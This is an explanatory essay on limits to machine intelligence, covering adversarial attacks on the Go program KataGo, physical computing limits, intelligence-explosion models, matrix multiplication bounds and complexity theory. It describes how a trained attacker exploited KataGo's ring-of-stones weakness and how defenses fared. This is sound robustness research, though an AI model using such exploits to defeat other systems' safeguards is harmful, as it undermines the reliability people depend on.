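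By the Elo formula, the attacker's 97% score against KataGo should give it a rating about 600 points higher than KataGo's. But KataGo beats the best professionals, professionals beat amateurs, and amateurs beat the attacker, so no list of ratings can fit all of these results. A high rating measures how well a player does against its usual opponents, and a new kind of opponent may do much better against it.

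People can use the attack too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it by studying the attacker's games. Playing without help from a computer, the researcher then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The researcher also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. A human professional with that head start would almost never lose.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions in which the attack was under way. The original attacker then lost all 50 games against a newer KataGo that searched only 32 positions per move. But after more training, the attacker won 47% of games against the same network when it searched 4,096 positions per move.

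Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses. The first was more of this special training, which they tested by attacking later versions of KataGo that had received it. The second was nine rounds in which KataGo learned to beat an attacker and the attacker then learned to beat it again. The third was a Go program they built with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the usual type caused the weakness.

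| Defense | Positions searched per move by the defender | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Special training, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Special training, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, against the final attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, against a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The 91% came from an entirely new trick. KataGo gave away two stones for no reason, and a rule against repeating positions then stopped it from recapturing. The other attackers all used variations on the ring, which look similar to people and are no harder to defend against. The defenses did make attacks more difficult. The attacker that won 81% of games in the fourth row won only 4% when the defender searched 4,096 positions per move.

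KataGo is at a disadvantage to a person because it doesn't learn between games. Someone who lost a ring of stones twice would start to watch for it. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack is easy, so a program that kept learning might fix these weaknesses one at a time. But neither KataGo's skill in ordinary games nor a great deal of extra search fixed them.

### Does anything besides speed and memory matter?

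*Superintelligence 5* summarizes the three forms of superintelligence that Bostrom describes in his book. A speed superintelligence does what a human can do, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that work together, and is best at problems they can divide up. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, much as people can do things other animals can't. Bostrom thinks each form could eventually create the others, so all three could do the same things.

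In chess, a thousand computers that divided a brute-force search perfectly would search about two half-moves deeper than one computer, the same gain as making that one computer a thousand times faster. A better method of evaluating positions is an improvement in quality. Jones's results in Hex show how more speed can improve quality, but only for a system with a good way to learn.

Braun's program without search closely resembles Vinge's dog, whose mind runs very fast but may never have a human insight. The network evaluates a position once and picks a move. On a computer a million times faster, it would pick the same move a million times sooner, and its rating would still be 1,658. Vinge added that a dog's mind might do better if someone cleverly rewired it before speeding it up. Adding search to the network is that kind of rewiring because it lets extra speed improve the network's play.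 With enough time, though, even a brute-force program that only counts pieces would search to the end of every game and play perfectly. Speed alone can therefore produce an insight only if the slower mind would eventually have reached it.

Deutsch thinks human minds are already wired in the right way, and that their hardware limits only speed and memory. He tells Patel that even if a machine had some special component for mathematical insight, an artificial device could compute the same signals and pass them to a human brain. He accepts that some problems would take longer than the age of the universe to solve, such as finding the shortest route through a long enough list of cities, known as the traveling salesman problem.

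Deutsch is right about what a person could compute in principle. Someone with Stockfish's code, a pencil and enough paper could work out its moves by hand, and so play exactly as well as Stockfish. If a move required 60 billion simple operations and the person did one per second, finding it would take about 1,900 years.

But by the same standard, even the crudest chess program is equal to Stockfish, since it too would play perfectly with enough time. For a game of 80 half-moves, brute force with perfect pruning would have to evaluate about 10^62 positions. At a billion billion positions per second, this would take more than 10^26 times the age of the universe. Looking just 24 half-moves ahead would take nearly seven billion billion positions with perfect pruning, but only about 1.3 million if each half-move multiplied the work by 1.8, as in the estimate for Stockfish. Even allowing for the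 good moves that Stockfish skips, its way of thinking helps as much as an enormous increase in speed would. Saying that two thinkers differ only in speed and memory therefore assumes that their programs are equally good.

Deutsch could reply that people can acquire better programs. A commenter on *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* objects that we can't wipe and reload our brains, so some ways of thinking may be permanently closed to us. Chess gives this some support, since no grandmaster can run Stockfish in their head even though its code is public. People can run it on a computer and play its moves, which is the sort of extension Deutsch has in mind, but they can do this without understanding why the moves are good.

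Deutsch would probably not accept chess as a test of general intelligence. In The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he says that human thinking is mainly about choosing motivations and that science begins with seeing a problem and guessing at explanations, and a chess program does neither. The attack on KataGo is a small example in favor of his main claim, that people can understand any explanation a machine could find. A machine discovered a strategy that Go players had missed in years of using KataGo, and a human expert understood it well enough from the game records to win with it.

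## The limits physics sets on a one-kilogram computer

If Deutsch is right that hardware limits only speed and memory, we can use physics to calculate the maximum of each. The physicist Seth Lloyd did this in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000) for a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one liter, roughly the size of a laptop. He made no assumptions about how engineers would build it, and found that it could do at most 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second and store about 2 × 10^31 bits.

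### Where the two numbers come from

A computer's energy limits its speed. For each operation, the computer has to change to a state fully distinguishable from its current one, as when a bit flips from 0 to 1. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a quantum system with average energy E takes at least h/4E seconds to do this, where h is Planck's constant, 6.6 × 10^−34 joule-seconds. One joule therefore allows at most 6 × 10^33 changes per second. By Einstein's formula E = mc², one kilogram is equivalent to 9 × 10^16 joules, which gives a limit of 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second.

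Running more parts in parallel doesn't raise the total number of operations the computer can perform per second. If an engineer divides the energy equally among a thousand parts, each one runs at a thousandth of the speed.

A computer's memory is limited by the number of states it can be in. Storing three bits takes eight states, and in general a system with N possible states can store log₂ N bits. Physicists use entropy to measure the number of states. Lloyd estimated the maximum entropy of one kilogram of matter in one liter by supposing that all of its mass had turned into light, which gives 2.13 × 10^31 bits. The estimate is not very sensitive to this assumption, since allowing 10,000 times as many types of particle would raise it only tenfold.

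Such a computer would be a ball of radiation at almost 600 million degrees, holding as much energy as a 21-megaton bomb. Its designers would have to control every detail of this radiation and remove errors, which leave the computer as heat. Lloyd calculates that it would overheat if it made more than about one error in ten billion operations. Even at that rate, it would have to take in and radiate 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun's output. He thinks it highly unlikely that anyone will reach these limits.

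He also describes a computer made of ordinary matter. A kilogram contains about 10^25 atomic nuclei, and each could store one bit. If the bits interacted through the normal forces between nuclei and electrons, the computer could do about 10^40 operations per second. Nobody knows how to build this either, and getting data in and out would be hard. At a trillion bits per second, reading 10^23 bits one after another would take more than 3,000 years.

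Compressing the one-kilogram computer into a black hole would leave its maximum speed unchanged but reduce its memory to 4 × 10^16 bits, and the black hole would evaporate in about 10^−19 seconds. A later paper, *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing*, suggests that gravity lowers Lloyd's speed limit by a factor of a thousand for parallel computation and a billion for serial computation, in which each step can start only after the previous one finishes.

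### Heat, storage and distance

Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing a bit releases a minimum amount of heat. When a computer resets a bit to 0, the information about whether it was 0 or 1 must pass into the random motion of nearby molecules. At room temperature the minimum is 2.9 × 10^−21 joules, so 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses, would allow at most 7 × 10^21 erasures per second.

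Landauer's limit applies only to steps that lose information. An AND operation loses some because an output of 0 could have come from three different pairs of inputs, while a NOT operation loses none because the output determines the input. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can be done with only reversible steps like NOT, so in principle there is no minimum energy per operation.

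The Bekenstein bound limits how much information a sphere can hold, whatever it contains. The maximum is proportional to the sphere's radius times its energy, and only a black hole reaches it. For one kilogram in a one-liter sphere, the maximum is 1.6 × 10^42 bits, far more than Lloyd's estimate for a liter of light.

In 1962, Hans Bremermann proposed a speed limit of mc²/h, or 1.4 × 10^50 bits per second for each kilogram. *Molecular Electronics* gives Lloyd's rate as 4mc²/h, four times as high. Lloyd notes that critics accused Bremermann of misinterpreting the uncertainty principle, so the Margolus–Levitin theorem is a better basis for such a limit.

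A bigger computer can have more energy and memory, but its parts are farther apart. Light takes 42 milliseconds to travel the width of the Earth, and a chip running at two billion cycles per second completes 85 million cycles in that time. A planet-sized computer could therefore do a vast number of calculations at once, but its two sides would have to work mostly independently.

Biological brains have the same problem at a smaller size. A fast nerve signal, at 100 meters per second, crosses a 15-centimeter brain in 1.5 milliseconds. Light covers 450 kilometers in that time, so a computer could be that wide and still be as well coordinated as a brain. But if it also had to think a million times faster than a person, it could be only 45 centimeters wide.

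### Brains and chips

Nobody knows how many operations per second the brain does. In 2020 the researcher Joseph Carlsmith estimated that a computer would probably need between 10^13 and 10^17 to match the brain, and the table uses 10^15. Nvidia rates Rubin, its 2026 AI chip, at 5 × 10^16 operations per second on four-bit numbers.

| System | Operations per second | Compared with the brain |
|---|---|---|
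| Human brain | 10^15 (very uncertain) | 1 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 5 × 10^16 | 50 |
| One kilogram of ordinary matter | 10^40 | 10^25 |
| Lloyd's limit for one kilogram | 5 × 10^50 | 5 × 10^35 |

The chip uses roughly 2,000 watts and the brain 20, so by these figures they perform a similar number of operations per joule. The comparison is rough, because multiplying two four-bit numbers differs from whatever happens at a synapse.

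Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov (2026), in *Photons = Tokens*, estimate that a language model uses about 1.8 joules to produce one token. At that rate, 20 watts would produce 11 tokens per second, or about eight words, roughly three times as fast as people talk. They calculate that this energy is 5 × 10^19 times Landauer's minimum. However, their minimum counts only the erasure of 12 bits per token, which treats the trillion or so operations behind each token as reversible. Their estimate that single logic gates use 1,000 to a million times Landauer's minimum is a better guide to how far ordinary chips could improve.

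### What the limits leave open

These limits apply to operations and memory, and how much intelligence a given number of operations can produce depends on the program. The brute-force chess program that would need to evaluate 10^62 positions to play perfectly would take thousands of years at Lloyd's limit, even if each position took only one operation, whereas Stockfish running on an ordinary laptop beats every human.

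Physics supports Kelly's view that intelligence must be finite, at least for a machine with finite mass and size. But these numbers don't support his suggestion that humans may already be at the maximum. If 10^15 operations per second are enough for a human mind and someone had the right program, a kilogram of ordinary matter could do as much thinking in about 25 nanoseconds as eight billion people do in a year.

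Genewein and colleagues list physics as one of six kinds of limit on a superintelligence, which they say would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent".

| Kind of limit | Examples |
|---|---|
| Fundamental physics | The speed of light, Landauer's minimum, Bremermann's limit and the Bekenstein bound |
| Real time | Experiments on organisms or economies take time if nobody can simulate them accurately |
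| Physical manipulation | Some arrangements of matter are impossible with finite space and energy, and building the rest takes time |
| Ignorance | Incomplete knowledge and imprecise measurements limit prediction and control |
| Complexity theory | Some problems may need too many steps, though approximate answers are often good enough |
| Logic | No program can answer certain questions |

They admit that it is hard to tell from this list whether a superintelligence could, for example, "cure" ageing, simulate a whole human brain or restore the climate and biodiversity of pre-industrial times.

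Lloyd's ordinary-matter computer could easily simulate a brain if 10^15 operations per second were enough. But a brain contains about 10^26 atoms, and simulations of molecules usually advance in steps of about 10^−15 seconds. Simulating every atom in real time would therefore take about 10^41 updates per second, which is too many for that computer. Whether it could simulate a brain depends on how much detail a mind requires, which is a question for neuroscience.

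### Growth without limit

A claim that intelligence could grow without limit may mean that it would eventually pass any given level, or that it would become infinite by a particular date. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains what each kind of growth would require.

Many models assume that an AI's capability, A, grows at a rate proportional to A^r, because better AI does better AI research. If r is 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. If the rate is A² and A starts at 1, going from 1 to 2 takes half a time unit, from 2 to 4 a quarter, and from 4 to 8 an eighth. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so A becomes infinite after one time unit. A also becomes infinite in a finite time for any other r above 1, though it can take longer. A formula in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari,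 2025) gives ten time units for r = 1.1.

Growth can be faster than any exponential without becoming infinite in a finite time. If A starts at 2 and grows at a rate of A log A, it squares every 0.69 time units, going from 2 to 4, then 16, then 256. A passes 10^44 within five time units, but it is still finite on every date.

Models like these treat improvement as continuous, while real AI systems improve in steps. Ord calls the time for one round of AI helping to make better AI the generation time. Suppose each generation takes a month and adds the square of the current capability, A, so that A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806. Only 12 generations fit into a year and each adds a finite amount, so A can't become infinite by any date.

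A can become infinite in a finite time only if the generation times shrink quickly enough to have a finite total. Times of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 1, but times of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on add up to infinity. If the times do shrink fast enough, A becomes infinite even if each generation adds only 1 to it.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI might improve the software around a model in seconds, but better pretraining takes months, and replacing today's machines for printing chips could take decades. He finds it plausible that growth will speed up as AI takes over the research, settle into a fast exponential when generation times stop falling, and then level off.

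An infinite value may also mean less than it seems to. Suppose we measure an AI by how many tasks it completes, on average, for each failure. As its reliability approaches 100%, this number goes to infinity, although the AI has only become perfect at those tasks. Taking logarithms doesn't remove the infinity, because if a measure becomes infinite on some date, so does its logarithm. Ord warns that the length of task an AI can complete, a popular measure of progress, could become infinite while the AI still lacked other important skills.

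Ord lists six kinds of ceiling that could stop the growth. The highest is on intelligence itself, since even a perfect reasoner (such as AIXI, at the top of the Legg–Hutter scale) needs evidence and can lose an unfair game. A given amount of energy and matter can also support only so much intelligence, and our solar system has only one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars. The best possible silicon chip and the best possible neural network may each be far below that limit. Training data may lack information that an AI needs. Finally, the process may stall early because of a weakness in the AI that started it.

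*The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) shows that endless improvement can have a ceiling. If the first generation gains 50% of the starting level and each later gain is half as big as the one before, intelligence never reaches twice its starting level. Gains of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink more slowly, and their total has no ceiling.

### Thorstad's case against the singularity

The physical limits on computing are so far above what the brain does that they don't rule out a machine vastly more capable than people. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) disputes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. Thorstad argues that growth will probably slow down long before it reaches the physical limits, and that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence that fast growth will last. Projections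 of fast growth can be badly wrong, as when a famous 1960 model projected that world population would become infinite by 2026.

Thorstad also gives reasons to expect a slowdown. Good ideas get harder to find. A billion dollars of drug research led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. Bottlenecks also limit progress, because if nine-tenths of a process becomes instant and the rest can't go any faster, the whole process is only ten times as fast. Chipmakers are running into physical limits such as heat and the size of atoms. Performance also grows more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

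Thorstad finds that Chalmers and Bostrom don't overcome these doubts. Chalmers assumes that greater intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, and cites how much more Alan Turing achieved than an average person. But Turing is a single example from the early days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Bostrom describes a scenario in which intelligence becomes infinite after 18 months. The scenario assumes that computers have doubled in power every 18 months with roughly constant effort, but the research effort behind chips rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014.

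The argument from performance depends partly on the choice of scale. Thorstad cites the linear rise of Elo ratings in chess and Go, but Ord points out that Elo is a logarithmic scale. Each extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so the same progress is exponential when measured in odds. This doesn't prove that intelligence grows exponentially, but it makes the linear rise in ratings weak evidence against exponential growth.

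Growth doesn't necessarily slow as ideas get harder to find either, because the number of AI researchers can grow too. Suppose AI does all the research, and doubling its efficiency lets a lab run twice as many AI researchers on the same computers. They duplicate some of one another's work, so they get only 1.6 times as much done. If the next doubling of efficiency requires 1.4 times as much work as the last, it takes only 88% as long, and growth accelerates. If it requires 1.8 times as much, growth slows. In the economic models Ord discusses, whether r is above or below 1 depends on whether the work done or the work required increases by the larger factor.

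Thorstad's own figures for chips are less discouraging than they look. Between 1971 and 2014, research effort rose 18-fold while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, so each doubling took only about 14% more research than the one before. A workforce that doubled each time the transistor count did could easily keep up. But AI needs more than chips, and new chip factories take years to build however many researchers there are.

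Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson reply to Thorstad and other critics in *Rebooting the Singularity*. A commenter objected online that copies of one AI are less useful than different human researchers, who bring their own ideas and training. Kirk-Giannini replied that a company that hires more and more engineers has to accept weaker ones, while every copy of a talented engineer named Ava would be as good as the original and could learn new things. The commenter agreed that a few copies would help but thought that a whole company of Avas would all have the same blind spots. The Go programs that share a weakness to a ring of stones are some evidence for this worry.

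Kirk-Giannini and Davidson also defend a weaker version of the hypothesis, which they consider nearly as worrying for AI safety and much easier to support. Thorstad's bottleneck example shows why a weaker version could still matter. If AI made research ten times as fast and then stopped speeding it up, there would be no explosion, but Ord notes that each year would still bring a decade of progress.

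## Matrix multiplication: a limit proved by mathematics

Physics limits how many operations a computer can do in a second. A mathematical proof can also show that a task needs at least a certain number of operations, whatever program is used. The best recent example is matrix multiplication, which is most of the computation in running a language model.

A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers. To multiply two square matrices, we take each row of the first and each column of the second, multiply their numbers in pairs and add up the results. If the first matrix has rows (a, b) and (c, d) and the second has rows (e, f) and (g, h), the product has these rows:

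(ae + bg, af + bh)

(ce + dg, cf + dh)

The schoolbook method takes eight multiplications, or 2³, to multiply two 2-by-2 matrices. The product of two n-by-n matrices has n² entries and each takes n multiplications, so the method needs n³ multiplications. For n = 1,000,000, that is 10^18.

The exponent of matrix multiplication is the lowest power of n at which the number of steps can grow, using any possible method. It ignores constant factors, so n³ steps and 5n³ steps both have an exponent of 3. At that exponent, doubling n multiplies the work by eight. The exponent can't be below 2 because, as Alman and Vassilevska Williams note, any method has to write out the n² entries of the answer.

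### Seven multiplications instead of eight

In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2-by-2 matrices with only seven multiplications:

- P1 = a(f − h)
- P2 = (a + b)h
- P3 = (c + d)e
- P4 = d(g − e)
- P5 = (a + d)(e + h)
- P6 = (b − d)(g + h)
- P7 = (a − c)(e + f)

Adding P1 and P2 gives af − ah + ah + bh, which is af + bh, the top right entry. P3 + P4 is the bottom left entry, P5 + P4 − P2 + P6 is the top left, and P5 + P1 − P3 − P7 is the bottom right.

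The saving grows with the size of the matrices because the letters can also stand for blocks of numbers. A 4-by-4 matrix is a 2-by-2 grid of 2-by-2 blocks, so multiplying two of them takes seven block products of seven multiplications each, or 49 instead of 64. For n = 1,024, Strassen's method needs about 280 million multiplications instead of 1.07 billion. Each doubling of n makes that count seven times larger, which corresponds to an exponent of about 2.807. Strassen's method uses more additions than the schoolbook method, but adding two large blocks is so much quicker than multiplying them that the additions don't affect the exponent.

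The table shows some of the later records, mostly taken from *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, a blog by the computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch. The last column leaves out constant factors.

| Method | Exponent | Growth in work when n doubles | Steps for n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schoolbook | 3 | 8 times | 10^18 |
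| Strassen, 1969 | 2.807 | 7 times | 7 × 10^16 |
| Coppersmith and Winograd, 1990 | 2.376 | 5.19 times | 1.8 × 10^14 |
| Alman and colleagues, 2024 | 2.3713 | 5.17 times | 1.7 × 10^14 |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | 2.25 | 4.76 times | 3.2 × 10^13 |
| What many researchers expected | 2 | 4 times | 10^12 |

Between 1990 and 2024 the exponent fell by less than 0.005. Many researchers still expected it to eventually reach 2, partly for aesthetic reasons. Chris Umans of Caltech said in Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) that he wanted the exponent to be 2 "because it's beautiful".

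### Nine fourths

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical manuscripts by an internal model, announcing them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. One contains a proof that the matrix multiplication exponent is at most 9/4, or 2.25. On November 24, OpenAI released a proof that it is also at least 9/4, so the exponent is exactly 9/4.

The October proof builds matrix products out of products of polynomials, which can be computed with fewer multiplications than the usual method takes. Multiplying 1 + 2x by 3 + 4x in the usual way takes four multiplications. The product has three coefficients, so its values at three points determine it. At x = 0, 1 and −1, the first polynomial equals 1, 3 and −1, and the second equals 3, 7 and −1. Multiplying the two values at each point gives 3, 21 and 1, and the only polynomial with at most three coefficients that has those values is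 3 + 10x + 8x². This takes three multiplications. For two polynomials with 100 coefficients each, the same method takes 199 multiplications instead of 10,000.

OpenAI's model found a way to get even more out of each multiplication. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) generalizes the trick and turns it into an explicit method. Suppose we want to multiply a polynomial A by each of the polynomials P1, P2, …, Pn.

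1. We multiply A by P1 − zP2, by P2 − zP3 and so on, where z is the variable. This takes one multiplication fewer than there are polynomials.
2. We multiply the second result by z, the third by z² and so on, which only shifts their coefficients, and add everything up. All the middle products cancel, leaving A × P1 and a shifted copy of A times the last polynomial.
3. If there are enough polynomials, these two products don't overlap, so we can read off A × P1 and work out the others by subtraction.
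4. There is also a gap between the two products, and Pass uses it to carry part of one more product.

In this way c multiplications produce c + 2 results, although the polynomials get slightly longer. Repeating the trick in many variables multiplies the saving. Pass shows that it can reach any exponent above this value:

3/2 × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c)

With c = 10 the formula gives 2.367, which is lower than the 2024 record, and with c = 100 it gives 2.261. As c grows, the ratio of the logarithms approaches 3/2, so the exponent approaches 3/2 × 3/2 = 9/4.

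Pass calls the method "galactic" because its constant factors are enormous. The 3.2 × 10^13 in the table leaves out these factors, so a real computer using the method on million-by-million matrices would need far more steps.

Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026), in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, proved that no combination of the October proof's ingredients can give an exponent below 9/4. A method with different ingredients might still have done better. The lower bounds known at the time did not rule this out, because the best ones were only a constant times n², such as Markus Bläser's 2.5n², and so were compatible with an exponent of 2.

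OpenAI's November proof rules out every method with an exponent below 9/4. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, outlines the proof, which is by contradiction. If such a method existed, we could use it to shrink a certain kind of network that tests whether the words in a list are all different, and we could shrink the result again as often as we liked. But a separate theorem sets a minimum size for these networks, and enough shrinking would take them below it, so no such method exists. OpenAI also wrote the proof of the exponent in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

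The limit applies to exact arithmetic circuits, which compute the exact product of any two n × n matrices by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing, starting from their entries. OpenAI's paper proves that every such circuit needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, even if additions and subtractions are free. For n = 1,000,000, that is at least about 1.6 × 10^13. The Lean version covers the exponent for circuits without division, but not this exact count.

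No system, however intelligent, can do better in this model. The schoolbook method uses 10^18 multiplications for this task, and a better algorithm can reduce that number by a factor of at most about 63,000. If the exponent had been 2, the factor might have been close to a million.

### What the experts expected

The limit comes from the problem itself, and the system found it after decades of human work had failed to. Experts had been wrong about where the limit was. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, a blog post from the day after the November release, Aaronson (2026) recalls that colleagues often expressed "extreme confidence" that the exponent was 2, though he had seen no strong argument for or against it.

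They had also misjudged how hard the limit would be to prove. Aaronson never expected a proof of any exponent above 2 to be much easier than settling P versus NP, the most famous open problem in computer science. Gasarch had started to think that the right exponent might be 2.25, but he writes in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that it never occurred to him that this could be proved. He adds that no one has yet proved the limit for Boolean circuits, which work on individual bits, though he thinks it probably holds there too.

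Experts overestimated what was possible in this case, but in October 2026 they turned out to have underestimated it for two other problems.

The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, as −8, 1 and 7 do in the list −8, −3, 1, 5, 7, 12. For a list of n numbers, trying every triple takes about n³ steps. A faster method sorts the list, then takes each number in turn and looks for a matching pair by moving inward from the two ends, which takes about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem asks for the shortest route between every two towns on a map. The textbook method goes through the towns one at a time and checks, for every pair, whether a detour through that town is shorter than the best route so far. With n towns and about n² pairs, that takes about n³ steps.

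Researchers widely believed that no method could lower these exponents of 2 and 3, on the evidence that many people had tried and failed. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) adds that each problem has 15 to 20 others tied to it, so that a faster method for one would give a faster method for all. Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, refuted both beliefs with a proof that an internal Anthropic model produced. The new exponents are 1.9992 and 2.9995.

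These improvements are far too small to be useful. Even ignoring constant factors, a 3SUM list would need about 10^376 numbers before the new method halved the work. But researchers had treated 2 and 3 as exact limits and built many other results on them. Nobody now knows where the real limits are, and they could be much lower.

Multiplying two whole numbers is a similar case. In 1971 Strassen and Arnold Schönhage conjectured that a computer could multiply two n-digit numbers in about n log n steps, and in 2019 David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven found a method that does. OpenAI's October release included a very slightly faster method, although n log n had looked like a natural stopping point. So a long record of failure is some evidence of a limit, but much weaker evidence than a proof, especially when the people who failed all used similar methods.

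### P versus NP, the halting problem and Legg's theorem

Some critics of superintelligence use more general limits from the theory of computing. Their best-known argument depends on the difference between finding an answer and checking it.

Checking a matrix product can be much easier than computing it. To check whether a matrix C is the product of A and B, we can pick a column of random numbers, multiply it by B and then by A, and compare the result with C times the same column. For n = 1,000,000 this takes 3 × 10^12 multiplications, a fifth of the minimum for computing the product. If the random numbers range from one to a million, a wrong C will pass at most one time in a million.

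P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. NP is the class of problems whose answers it can check that quickly. The standard example in NP is satisfiability, the problem of finding out whether any assignment of true or false to a list of variables meets every condition in a list, such as "x is true or y is false". Checking one assignment is easy, but n variables have 2^n assignments. With 300 variables there are 2 × 10^90, and a one-kilogram computer at Lloyd's limit would need more than 10^21 times the age of the universe to try them all. A computer a million times faster could handle only 20 more variables in the same time.

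A fast method for satisfiability would give a fast method for every problem in NP, including many problems in scheduling, routing and design. Most experts believe that P and NP are different, which means that no such method exists. If they are right, even a superintelligence couldn't solve every large problem of this kind.

As of late November 2026, nobody had proved that P ≠ NP. OpenAI and Anthropic had just proved that VP and VNP are different, which is the corresponding statement for arithmetic circuits, and Aaronson wrote that a proof for P and NP no longer felt far off. The evidence for P ≠ NP is better than it was for the 3SUM conjecture, because so many different problems would become easy if P ≠ NP were false.

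P ≠ NP would also leave open how hard the problems are. Many researchers had accepted a stronger claim, the exponential-time hypothesis, which says that the work for satisfiability must grow at least as fast as 2^(cn) for some fixed c above zero. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes an OpenAI method that disproves it. The work still grows enormously with n, but not quite as fast as the hypothesis requires.

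In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to tell correctly, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. Suppose a program H could. We could then write a program D that reads any program and uses H to check whether that program would stop when given its own text. If H answers "stops", D runs for ever, and if H answers "runs for ever", D stops. When we give D its own text, it does the opposite of what H answered, so H is wrong about D.

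This limit applies to every computer, and to people too if brains are computable, so it doesn't give people an advantage over machines. Very hard individual cases can still be settled. For example, a programmer can write a program that searches for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and stops only if it finds one. Nobody knew whether the program would ever stop until November 2026, when the hypothesis was proved with Anthropic's AI, which means it never will.

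Shane Legg proved a related theorem about prediction in *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006). He considered programs that read a sequence of 0s and 1s and predict the next digit, and counted a sequence as learned if the program eventually stops making mistakes. For any such predictor, we can construct a sequence in which every digit is the opposite of the one predicted, so the predictor never stops making mistakes. The program that generates this sequence is hardly longer than the predictor, since it only has to run the predictor and flip the result. A predictor that can learn every sequence that a program of up to a million bits can generate must therefore be about a million bits long or longer.

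A very powerful predictor therefore can't be simple. The ideal predictor inside AIXI has a short definition, but no computer can run it. Legg also showed that, beyond some level of complexity, such powerful predictors exist but mathematicians can't prove that any particular predictor is one of them.

Legg's theorem is a good reason to doubt that someone will write a superintelligent program that fits on one page, but it doesn't set a limit anywhere near human ability. The human genome holds only about six billion bits, and a language model with a trillion four-bit parameters has room for four trillion. Nobody knows how many bits a system would need to predict the world better than people do, and the theorem doesn't help us find out, because the sequences it uses are constructed only to defeat one predictor.

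### Getting around the worst case

The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen replied to such arguments in the essay *Complexity no Bar to AI*. Most of these limits concern the worst case, meaning the hardest problem of a given size, and an AI rarely has to solve that problem exactly.

Typical cases may be much easier. Engineers who design chips routinely solve satisfiability problems with hundreds of thousands of variables, because the conditions in a real design have structure that a program can use. In 2006 a team of mathematicians also solved a large case of the traveling salesman problem, which Deutsch gave as an example of something that could take longer than the age of the universe. They found a route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that no other route was shorter.

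An approximate answer may also be good enough. A fast method known since 1976 always finds a route at most 50% longer than the shortest one, as long as a detour is never shorter than going direct. In 2020 researchers improved the guarantee, though only by about one part in 10^36. Practical programs usually get within a few percent, even for very long lists of cities. A delivery company may win most of the business with routes only slightly shorter than its rivals', even if they aren't the shortest possible.

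People can often choose a different problem, too. Programmers who need to be sure their software will stop can use a language that only allows loops that must end, so they don't have to solve the halting problem. The limit on matrix multiplication also lets people choose a different problem. Amanov and his co-authors show that multiplying an n²-by-n matrix by an n-by-n² one takes little more than n⁴ steps, about as many as there are entries in the answer. Many large matrices consist mostly of zeros, which a program can skip, and language models work well with rounded numbers, so they don't need exact products.

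Branwen's reply is weakest for cryptography. The people who design codes choose problems whose typical cases seem hard, and an attacker gains nothing from a key that is nearly right. If those problems really are hard, no amount of intelligence will solve them quickly. But their hardness is an unproved assumption, like the one about 3SUM. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

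## Weather forecasting: a limit on prediction

Weather forecasters never have complete data, so they face a different limit from the one on matrix multiplication, which concerns the work needed to get an answer from complete data. The equations for moving air contain no randomness, unlike the choices that set a minimum error for text prediction. But nobody can measure the whole atmosphere exactly, and small errors in the starting state grow until the forecast is no better than the average for the time of year.

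### Two ways for errors to grow

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz described two versions of this problem. In a simple model from 1963, errors grow at a steady exponential rate. Suppose they double every two days. If the initial errors are a thousand times smaller, they take about ten doublings to grow back to their original size, because 2^10 is 1,024, so the forecast stays useful for about 20 more days. Making them a million times smaller adds about 40 days. Better measurements always extend the forecast, but the accuracy required rises steeply, and adding a year would take errors about 10^55 times smaller.

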